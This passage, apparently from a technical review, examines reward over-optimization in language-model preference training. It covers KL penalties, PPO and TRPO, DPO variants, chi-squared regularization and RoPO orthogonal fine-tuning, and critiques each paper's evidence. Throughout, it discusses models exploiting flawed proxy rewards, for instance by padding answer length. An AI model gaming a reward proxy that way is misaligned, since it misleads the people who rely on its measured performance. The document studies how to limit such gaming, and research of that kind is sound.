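| Confinement to chosen output directions | Outputs orthogonal to the chosen directions | Nothing | Size and form of changes within those directions |

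## Limiting how far behavior moves: KL penalties and trust regions

Most preference training already limits how far the model's behavior can move, so a restriction on the weights is worth using only if it improves on that. Of the three standard tools, only a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model limits total drift. TRPO sets a hard limit on each training step, and PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large steps.

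### Total drift and single steps

The KL penalty, $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, depends on where the model ends up, however many steps the run takes to get there. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the penalty also implies a ceiling. For the reference model the penalty is zero, so any model that does at least as well on the penalized objective satisfies

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] \le R_{\max}$$

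With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 10. This limit doesn't exist if the reward is unbounded, and it is looser for methods that update the reference model during training. Even with the limit, the weights can change a lot in directions that barely affect the outputs.

Limits on single steps are instead meant to keep advantage estimates reliable. In each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each choice in the current model's answers, meaning how much better that choice turned out than the model's average. These estimates become unreliable if one update changes the model a lot, because they are based on answers from before the update.

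Schulman and colleagues designed TRPO, short for trust region policy optimization, in 2015 to prevent this. In each round it approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \delta$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and $A$ is the advantage. The solution then replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next round measures its distance from there.

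Under the theorem behind TRPO, stated in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), the new model's expected reward is at least the estimate minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence at any $s$, with $C = 4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the theorem guarantees improvement only for very small steps. The practical algorithm is looser because it limits the average divergence instead of the largest, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. The theorem guarantees steady improvement only on the reward used in training, even if that reward is a flawed proxy.

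*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced the hard limit with a cheaper device. If $\rho$ is the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 10 percent. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises as the probability increases to 12 percent, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 8 percent, then stays flat. When the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects the mistake. The probability can still move past these limits because updates for other tokens also affect it.

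The next round starts from the new probability. A token at 10 percent can go to 12 percent, then to 14.4 percent, and could be almost certain after 13 rounds without leaving the clipping range. A token starting at one in a million would need 76 rounds. Against a fixed proxy, a limit on each step therefore sets roughly how many rounds an exploit needs to become dominant, but doesn't prevent it.

Gao and colleagues saw this accumulation in their runs. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The slower drift that PPO's own step control produces also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

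### The curve from 2022

The same experiments gave the field its usual description of over-optimization. Gao and colleagues used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons from the gold reward model, a tenth of which they kept for testing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

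Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's coefficient. The formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the slope of the gold reward is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which is zero when $\log d = 1$. The reward therefore peaks at 1.36 when $d = e$, a KL divergence of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. It returns to zero when $\log d = 2$, a KL divergence of $e^4 \approx 54.6$. For any constants, the reward returns to zero at $e^2$ times the KL divergence of the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, and in this example every KL divergence between 4 and 12 gives at least 96 percent of the maximum. A developer who can't observe the true reward has some room for error in choosing where to stop, but only if the constants are known.

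Larger reward models lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ nearly unchanged. If $\beta$ fell to 0.4, the peak would rise to 1.79 and move to a divergence of 20.1. The KL penalty only made runs settle earlier on the same curve and did not measurably move the frontier.

Fresh data should help more. If developers used $k$ reward models in succession, each trained on fresh data, and if the constants stayed the same and the distances $d$ added up, the formula predicts that the final gold reward would rise by $\beta d \log k$. In the worked example, using four reward models instead of one would raise the reward at $d = e$ from 1.36 to 3.24. The paper didn't test this prediction, which must fail for large enough $k$.

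### The same hump without a reward model

DPO starts from the same penalized objective, but in practice its coefficient $\beta$ holds the model only loosely near the reference. Each preference pair usually has one recorded winner, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ between the two log ratios grows, whatever $\beta$ is. IPO, a related method, uses the loss $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which is smallest at $h = 1/\beta$, or 10 for $\beta = 0.1$.

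In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues compared three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model reached the largest KL divergence and over-optimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 2022 formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the formula's logarithm.

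The experiments also suggest that a tight limit can change what the model learns. In regressions of DPO's implicit reward on answer length, length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. The paper's hypothesis is that a model with little capacity or little room to move relies on the simplest features of the preference data. If so, a strict limit could reduce the total change in behavior while making padding a larger share of it.

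The usual training statistics also don't show when to stop. Within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking answers had no clear relationship to the win rate.

### How much divergence the data can support

The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. Every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. After $M$ comparisons and with an average KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain over the reference model can't exceed

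$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ gains nothing because the data cover a limited number of answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about answers outside the comparisons. Even a perfect ranking of the relevant answers gives at most the best of $2pM$ normal draws, which is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

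If $p$ were 0.01, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL budget of about 8.7 and a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget only to 11.0 and the maximum gain to 4.7.

This explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it later falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward, and optimizing the proxy further never hurts on average. The decline in real training must come from reward models that are less accurate than their data allow, for instance because they extrapolate from response length.

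Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward reached by selecting among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and the tests couldn't distinguish it from the prediction. For the two larger proxies without label noise, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$.

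These results come from selecting or reweighting answers that the reference model had already written, not from training a language model against the proxy. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a divergence of only about 8. The 2022 study showed that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain, so $\log(pM)$ is better read as a rule for how the divergence budget should grow than as the exact value to use in training.

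### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence is not always safe, although all these results treat it as safe. Their argument depends on the tail of the reward error, the difference between the proxy and true rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

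Suppose the error of the reference model's answers exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A model that gives such an answer one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference, adds at least 10 to the average error. The cost in KL divergence is tiny:

$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.0105$$

Errors above a million, occurring once in 100,000 answers, add 10 to the average error with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, adding 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

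Almost all of this model's answers are the same as before, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction works for any heavy-tailed error, any gain in proxy reward and any positive KL limit, provided the true reward is light-tailed. They don't show that training would find such a model. An answer that occurs once in 100 million samples will probably never come up in a training run, and they consider it more likely that divergence and reward would grow together. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, where they expect little improvement in true reward to remain once the proxy reward is very large.

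The reward models they tested did not appear to have this problem. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha for 16,000 answers by a Llama model were approximately normal. A search for adversarial inputs found higher scores, but the inputs were so improbable that using the best of them 1 percent of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. A bounded reward rules out the problem, because Pinsker's inequality then limits the rise in average reward just as it limits the rise in any behavior's probability.

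Light tails alone don't prevent over-optimization, but they do if the error $X$ is also independent of the true reward $V$. The best penalized model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$, so weakening the penalty always shifts probability toward answers with higher $V$. True reward would therefore not rise and then fall as the penalty weakens. Since experiments do find this pattern, Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality.

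They give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has random errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only for answers with true rewards between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every quality level. Yet the highest proxy scores almost all belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors, and selecting for ever higher scores takes the true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a true reward near 1 makes an extreme score much more likely than one near 0.)

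### Chi-squared in place of KL

A penalty that grows faster for rare answers might do better. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The model that raises the share of long answers from 50 to 90 percent has a KL divergence of 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.32. A model that raises the probability of one odd answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 has a lower KL divergence, 0.26, but a much higher chi-squared divergence, 12.5. The preference data probably contain many long answers and hardly any examples of the odd one, so the reward model's score for the odd answer is little more than a guess.

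The chi-squared divergence measures this risk directly. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the true one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r| \le \sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}(\hat r - r)^2}$$

If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference model's answers, its average error is at most 0.13 after the change in length and 0.51 after the change to the odd answer. KL divergence gives no such bound. The chi-squared penalty also deals with the heavy-tailed example, where a change that produces a gain of 10 has a KL divergence of 0.0105 but a chi-squared divergence of about 50.

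Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes DPO by replacing each log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing both the KL and χ² divergences. Under a KL penalty alone, the best model can multiply an answer's probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Under the mixed penalty, the factor is at most about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. For $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$, that is 11 instead of 22,026.

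One of the paper's examples compares the KL penalty with the mixed penalty. A reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers once in 200 times, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the rest of its answers are also worth 0. With 100 preference pairs, there is a 13 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model has no data to distinguish them. Suppose it swaps their scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best model under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 60 percent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. The best model under the mixed penalty gives that answer 3 percent of the time and averages 0.47. Under the KL penalty, no choice of coefficient raises the average above 0.42.

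A right guess would earn the KL-penalized model 0.80. If the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, that model averages 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 under the mixed penalty. So in this example chi-squared protects against a bad guess but doesn't raise the average. It should raise the average too if most of the rare answers that a reward model overrates are bad, which seems likely.

The general theorem guarantees that χPO performs nearly as well as any model whose answers the preference data cover well. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model class that contains the best penalized model. The paper proves that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences that needn't follow a consistent ranking.

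χPO was also tested on the Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
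| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO is much more forgiving of a weak penalty or a long run, which is valuable when nobody knows the right settings in advance. But the best results of the two methods are indistinguishable, and at $\beta = 0.05$ χPO also declined after four passes. It drifted less than DPO at the same $\beta$, so some of its advantage may come simply from moving more slowly along the curve. The experiment doesn't show that chi-squared raises the peak.

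### When a cautious start seems to backfire

Many developers train in two stages, first offline on recorded preferences and then online against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more cautious first stage made the second less safe, contrary to what one would expect. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a higher value means a stricter penalty. They then trained each model on grade-school math problems against the average score of three small reward models, and used the share of correct answers as the true reward.

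Hacking here means the amount by which the proxy reward exceeded the true reward, added up over the run, with each reward first divided by its initial size. The total rose with the strictness of the offline penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The online penalty's coefficient was also proportional to $\beta$, so the strictest run differed from the others in both stages, and the design can't isolate the effect of the offline stage. There were only three settings, with no report of how much results varied between repeated runs, and three numbers in random order will be in increasing order one time in six.

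The measure of hacking is a bigger problem. For most of the training, the gap between proxy and true reward was negative, which means no hacking by the paper's definition, though the text wrongly describes a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million. An initial accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide every later accuracy by a rounding constant of about $10^{-7}$, turning 36 percent correct into 3 million. If that is what happened, this run's low total of 31.1 means little, because it leaves out any hacking at evaluations where the model got even one problem right.

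The proposed mechanism isn't convincing either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that strict DPO makes answers less varied, which leaves the model more exposed to the reward models' blind spots. But the measured entropy, a standard measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three models, and they prove in the appendix that entropy rises with $\beta$ instead of falling. The reward models did disagree more about the stricter models' answers, with an average spread of 2.09 at the highest $\beta$ and 1.80 at the lowest, which may be worth following up. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three runs per setting for replications. Using the same online penalty for every model would also show whether the offline stage matters.

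## Rotating the weights: orthogonal updates in preference training

Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization (RoPO) is the most direct test so far of whether an orthogonal restriction reduces over-optimization. Yang and colleagues kept DPO's loss, including its implicit KL constraint, but let training change the weights only by rotating and rescaling the neurons of certain matrices. The resulting models wrote shorter answers than models trained with ordinary DPO and won more comparisons once length was taken into account. However, the paper's controls suggest that preserving the angles between neurons explains at most a small part of the effect.

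### Where the method came from

*Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) used rotations to train classifiers from scratch. Randomly initialized neurons point in almost evenly spread directions, so their hyperspherical energy starts low, and rotating all the neurons in a layer together keeps it low. In 2023, *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* applied rotations to pretrained image generators, this time to preserve whatever energy the model already had. It trained them to draw a particular subject from a few photos, or to follow a control signal such as a map of where objects should go. On the control task, the method converged with 5 percent of the training images, while LoRA needed about half.

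A layer whose neurons have 4,096 weights each can rotate in about 8.4 million independent ways, so most variants are limited to a small family of rotations. The original method splits the coordinates into blocks and rotates each block separately. Blocks of 32 coordinates require 63,488 trainable parameters. HRA, a later variant, chains Householder reflections instead.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* that, among the approximate versions, a shorter Cayley series than the usual default is closer to orthogonal and equally accurate on language tasks. At $q = 0.5$, the shorter series changes the lengths of the neurons of $W_0$ by 0.8 percent, compared with 6 percent for the default.

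### What DPO does to the angles

Yang and colleagues first measured hyperspherical energy in the query and value matrices of a model's first two layers. In the attention mechanism, the query matrix helps determine which earlier words a word draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers lowered the energy, and DPO then raised it. The rise was larger when $\beta$ was smaller, meaning the KL constraint was weaker. They concluded that DPO pushes neurons into similar directions, and that this damages knowledge stored in the angles between them and leads to rambling answers.

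These measurements show only a correlation. A smaller $\beta$ lets the outputs and the weights move further, so energy and over-optimization would probably rise together even if neither affected the other.

Energy also changes less consistently across layers than the published figures suggest. The first version of the paper, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), reported that energy rose in the middle and upper layers but fluctuated in the lower ones. The published version shows increases in layers 0 and 1, the lowest. The first version's plot against $\beta$ sums absolute changes, so falls in energy count the same as rises. Energy is also very sensitive to close pairs: two neurons 10 degrees apart contribute eight times as much as two at right angles, so a few nearly parallel neurons could account for much of an increase.

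RoPO is a better test of cause because it holds the energy exactly fixed, and answers still became longer. On AlpacaEval 2, the mean answer length of Mistral-7B rose from 790 to 1,042, 45 percent of the increase under ordinary DPO. For Llama-2-13B it rose from 1,093 to 1,336, 85 percent of DPO's increase. Some of the extra length may be useful detail, but none of it can come from changes in the angles of the rotated matrices, because those angles stayed the same.

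### How RoPO rotates the weights

RoPO separates each neuron's length from its direction, as DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also does. With neurons as columns, the layer computes

$$z = m \odot \big((R\hat{W})^\top x\big)$$

Here $\hat{W}$ holds the original neurons scaled to length one and stays frozen. Training adjusts the orthogonal matrix $R$ and the vector $m$, which holds one length per neuron and multiplies the outputs entry by entry.

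As with other rotations that include a trainable scale, the angles don't change as long as every length stays positive, but the lengths and singular values can. This may matter little in practice because even ordinary DPO seems to barely change singular values.

The rotation has a global part and a local part, $R = G_1 G_2 H$. The global part consists of two Householder reflections:

$$H = (I - 2u_1u_1^\top)(I - 2u_2u_2^\top)$$

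where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are trainable vectors of length one. Together the reflections rotate the plane containing $u_1$ and $u_2$ by twice the angle between them, and leave everything at right angles to that plane in place.

The main text of the published paper omits the second 2, though the appendix has the correct formula. The omission must be a misprint, because $I - u_2u_2^\top$ erases the component along $u_2$ instead of reversing it, so the matrix isn't orthogonal. Both vectors start as $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so with the 2 included, the reflections cancel and training begins with the reference model, as intended. Without it, training would begin with a layer that ignores its first input coordinate.

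The local part consists of Givens rotations, each of which turns one pair of coordinates by a trainable angle. $G_1$ pairs coordinates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while $G_2$ pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. All the angles start at zero.

These two chains can't carry every vector to every other vector of the same length, so they can't produce every rotation, contrary to what Yang and colleagues state. In four dimensions, for example, $G_2$ leaves $(1,0,0,0)$ unchanged, and $G_1$ then mixes its first coordinate only with the second, so the vector can't reach $(0,0,0,1)$. The reflections can carry it there, but they move the other neurons at the same time. For neurons with 4,096 weights, RoPO chooses its rotation with 12,287 trainable numbers, while the space of possible rotations has 8.4 million dimensions. RoPO is therefore much more restrictive than orthogonality alone, and its benefits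 may not come from orthogonality.

The method updates only the query and value matrices, training 0.0151 percent of the model's parameters. LoRA at rank 4 on the same matrices trains about twice as many parameters, and the ordinary DPO baseline trains all of the model's parameters.

### Results beside the controls

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. Each model was trained first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. A judge model compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80).

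In a separate experiment to measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions until it answered 85.0 percent of the test questions correctly. They then gave it instruction and preference training and tested it again. The last column of the table shows the retest results, and the other columns are for Mistral-7B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled (%) | Answer length, AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench win rate, length-weighted (%) | Answer length, MT-Bench | Commonsense accuracy afterwards (%) |
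|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.5 | 790 | 12.8 | 808 | not reported in the final version |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 9.7 | 1,347 | 14.8 | 1,591 | 83.8 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 8.1 | 1,194 | 13.8 | 1,390 | not reported |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 962 | 16.0 | 920 | 85.0 |
| DPO with DoRA | 10.0 | 967 | 17.0 | 953 | not reported |
| SamPO | 11.2 | 1,156 | 22.1 | 1,286 | 84.2 |
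| RoPO | 11.4 | 1,042 | 24.0 | 970 | 85.4 |

The apparently large gap on MT-Bench depends on how the paper corrects for length. The length-weighted win rate is the raw win rate multiplied by the length of GPT-4's answers and divided by the length of the model's. If two models win equally often, the one with answers half as long scores twice as high.

Multiplying the published scores by answer length undoes the length correction, and GPT-4's answer length cancels out in a comparison of two models. For Mistral-7B, RoPO's raw win rate is 2 percent higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, 3 percent lower on Arena-Hard and 1 percent lower on MT-Bench (relative differences, not percentage points). The two models' answers therefore won about equally often, but RoPO's were shorter, which is still an improvement for readers who prefer concise answers. For Llama-2-13B, RoPO's raw win rate was 9, 21 and 45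 percent higher on the three benchmarks, and its answers were nearly as long as DPO's, so brevity explains little of its advantage there.

The smaller differences may be noise. With 805 questions, a win rate near 10 percent has a standard error of about one point, so RoPO's lead over SamPO on AlpacaEval 2 is too small to distinguish from noise. With 80 questions, a win rate near 20 percent has a standard error of 4.5 points. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated training runs. Five human annotators also compared answers from the Llama-3-8B models, and Yang and colleagues report a statistically significant result in RoPO's favor.

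The 2024 version lists GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the 2025 version lists GPT-4o, yet the baselines' length-weighted scores are the same in both after rounding. The paper doesn't explain this, and two different judges would be unlikely to agree that closely. If GPT-4 Turbo judged the baselines and GPT-4o judged only the new methods, the comparison between them isn't fair. One version may simply list the wrong judge.

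SamPO is an important comparison because it doesn't restrict the weights. Instead, it changes DPO's loss so that longer answers don't get larger gradient updates. It came close to RoPO on Mistral-7B but did clearly worse on Llama-2-13B, where it got 14.2 percent on MT-Bench against RoPO's 22.4 percent.

The evidence on forgetting is weaker than the evidence on answer quality. Ordinary DPO lost 1.2 points of commonsense accuracy, LoRA lost nothing and RoPO gained 0.4. LoRA doesn't preserve angles, so preserving them isn't necessary for retaining this knowledge. But LoRA won only 9.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, while DPO won 11.6 percent and RoPO won 13.7 percent. Other preference methods lost up to 15 points of commonsense accuracy, but not all of that was lost knowledge, because some models wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing it, or answered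 that they didn't know.

RoPO improved some aspects of the model's answers but not others. When asked "What should i call you?", the RoPO model gave its name as Assistant, mentioned three alternatives and stopped. But it put the probability that two dice total at least 3 at 8/9 instead of 35/36, because it counted rolls such as two 2s as totals of 2 or less. The DPO model's answer to the dice question was longer and worse, and included an impossible probability of 91/36.

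### Angles, capacity or a slower run

Unlike ordinary DPO, RoPO trains only two kinds of matrices, adjusts far fewer parameters, uses a different learning rate and preserves angles. Ablations of the 2024 version of RoPO, which used four chains of Givens rotations and no reflections, help to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives the average drop in length-weighted win rate over three benchmarks and two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

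| Change to the 2024 version | Angles preserved | Trainable numbers | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains turn in the same direction | Yes | Same | 1.9 |
| Rotation on the other side of the matrix | No | Same | 2.5 |
| Neuron lengths frozen | Yes | About a third fewer | 5.4 |
| Half of the rotations removed | Yes | About a third fewer | 6.8 |

Letting the angles change lowered performance by 2.5 points. Freezing the lengths, which makes the update exactly orthogonal, lowered it by more than twice as much. This suggests that preserving the pretrained geometry is not the main benefit, since the exactly orthogonal version should otherwise have done well.

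The first row suggests that even the 2.5 points may be noise. Turning a pair of coordinates clockwise by $\theta$ is the same as turning it counterclockwise by $-\theta$. The angles are trainable and start at zero, so reversing the direction of some chains shouldn't matter, because training would learn the opposite signs. Unless the two versions differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention, the 1.9 points must come from randomness in training and evaluation.

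Another doubt is that Yang and colleagues wrote the layer as $(RW)x$, without the transpose, in the 2024 version. Taken literally, this formula rotates the outputs, and the control in the second row would be the one that preserves the neurons' angles. The published version has the transpose, so this is probably a notation error, but only the code could show which side the experiment rotated.

If the labels are right, the control also shows that shorter answers don't depend on preserving the angles. On Mistral-7B, rotating on the other side produced about 84 percent of RoPO's reduction in length relative to DPO on all three benchmarks. The result was less consistent on Llama-3-8B, where DPO had lengthened answers less. LoRA and DoRA, which don't preserve angles either, gave shorter answers than RoPO.

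Small capacity is a plausible alternative explanation. With half of the rotations removed, Mistral-7B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 had a mean length of 847, close to the 790 before preference training, and its length-weighted win rate was 8.2 percent. The full 2024 version reached 1,038 and 13.0 percent, and ordinary DPO reached 1,347 and 10.2 percent. These could be three points on a single curve that rises and then falls, with the smallest adapter stopping before the peak and DPO going past it. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Among more than 12 adapter methods, those with extremely few trainable parameters learned much less. Such a limit would restrict the learning of useful skills as well as exploits.

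The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA trains more of them than RoPO and still changed the answers less. One reason may be the learning rate, which was 0.00002 for LoRA and DoRA and 0.001 for RoPO. Learning rates for such different parameters aren't directly comparable, but LoRA's short answers and low win rate are what one would expect from too little training. The comparison with DoRA has the same problem. RoPO beat DoRA on every benchmark at similar answer lengths, which favors RoPO's parameterization, but it isn't clear that both methods were trained at their best settings.

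The comparison with stricter DPO ($\beta = 0.3$) gives the best hint that RoPO moves the frontier between drift and quality. Over one pass through the data, RoPO's log ratios on preferred and rejected answers changed much as the stricter DPO's did, while RoPO ranked the pairs about as accurately as DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. RoPO's final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.4 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for the stricter DPO. If the two models really drifted equally far, RoPO achieved a better trade-off.

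But the log ratios are computed on answers in a dataset, whereas the KL divergence that defines the frontier is an average over answers that the trained model writes. The paper doesn't plot any measure of true quality against this KL divergence, and it gives results for only two values of $\beta$ and only for finished models. Summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues showed that the quality of a model trained by DPO with a weak constraint can peak after a quarter of one pass through the data, so an earlier checkpoint of ordinary DPO might have matched RoPO. A fair test would train the same matrices with the same number of trainable parameters, with and without the orthogonality constraint, tune the learning rate for each, and score checkpoints throughout training.

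### Evidence from outside preference training

No independent group appears to have repeated RoPO's preference experiments. The other evidence on orthogonality comes from image generation and supervised fine-tuning, where the results conflict.

In the original 2023 experiments, the model could no longer generate any realistic image when the orthogonality constraint was removed. Bini, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *ETHER*, repeated the comparison and found no such effect. Their control had the same block structure, starting point and number of trainable parameters as orthogonal fine-tuning, but let the matrices take any form. When the task was to follow a map of objects, a standard measure of overlap was 24.5 percent with the constraint and 24.3 percent without it. A measure of image quality, for which lower is better, was 31.1 with the constraint and 29.9 without. Scores for drawing a particular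 subject were also nearly identical. The hyperspherical energy did change without the constraint, so the control did test whether preserving that energy matters.

Differences appeared only at high learning rates, where both versions did badly. Too high a learning rate might therefore explain the 2023 failure, although neither paper establishes this.

Bini and colleagues also proposed ETHER+, which deliberately breaks orthogonality. It multiplies the weight matrix on both sides by matrices of the form $I - uu^\top + vv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. ETHER+ changed the energy even more than the unconstrained control, yet raised the overlap to 27.3 percent. Each multiplier stays within a Frobenius distance of 2 from the identity matrix, however long training lasts. Bini and colleagues conclude that a limit on distance matters more than constant energy. This would make ETHER+ more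 like a norm bound than like RoPO.

The group that developed orthogonal fine-tuning doesn't seem to have responded directly to this control experiment. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues cited ETHER as related work without discussing the experiment. Several of the same researchers later worked on *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of adaptation and forgetting. At similar parameter budgets, orthogonal fine-tuning had the best trade-off between learning a new task and keeping general abilities. *PEFT-Arena* links forgetting to distortion of the distances between the model's internal representations. This explanation differs from the one behind RoPO, because preserving the angles between neurons doesn't by itself preserve distances between representations after several layers.

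The clearest evidence that orthogonality can matter comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their method multiplies the weights by $I + S$, where $S^\top = -S$. This is a rotation only to first order, and it stretches some directions by up to a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \|S\|^2}$, where $\|S\|$ is the spectral norm. The method periodically replaces the multiplier with the nearest exact rotation, merges it into the weights and resets $S$ to zero. On PEFT-Arena, a model lost 2.53 points of general ability when trained with one such correction per pass through the data, and 13.35 points when trained without corrections. On ordinary language tasks, the difference was at most 1.68 points.

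Another test counts against the idea that the angles themselves store the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues replaced the final multiplier of the model trained without corrections with the nearest exact rotation. This restored the pretrained neurons' lengths and angles exactly, but recovered only 0.24 points of the lost ability. Restoring the angles at the end did not protect the model the way staying close to a rotation during training did. The corrections also restart $S$ from zero each time, which changes training in other ways, so part of the benefit may come from the restarts.

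## Low-rank updates in preference training and reinforcement learning

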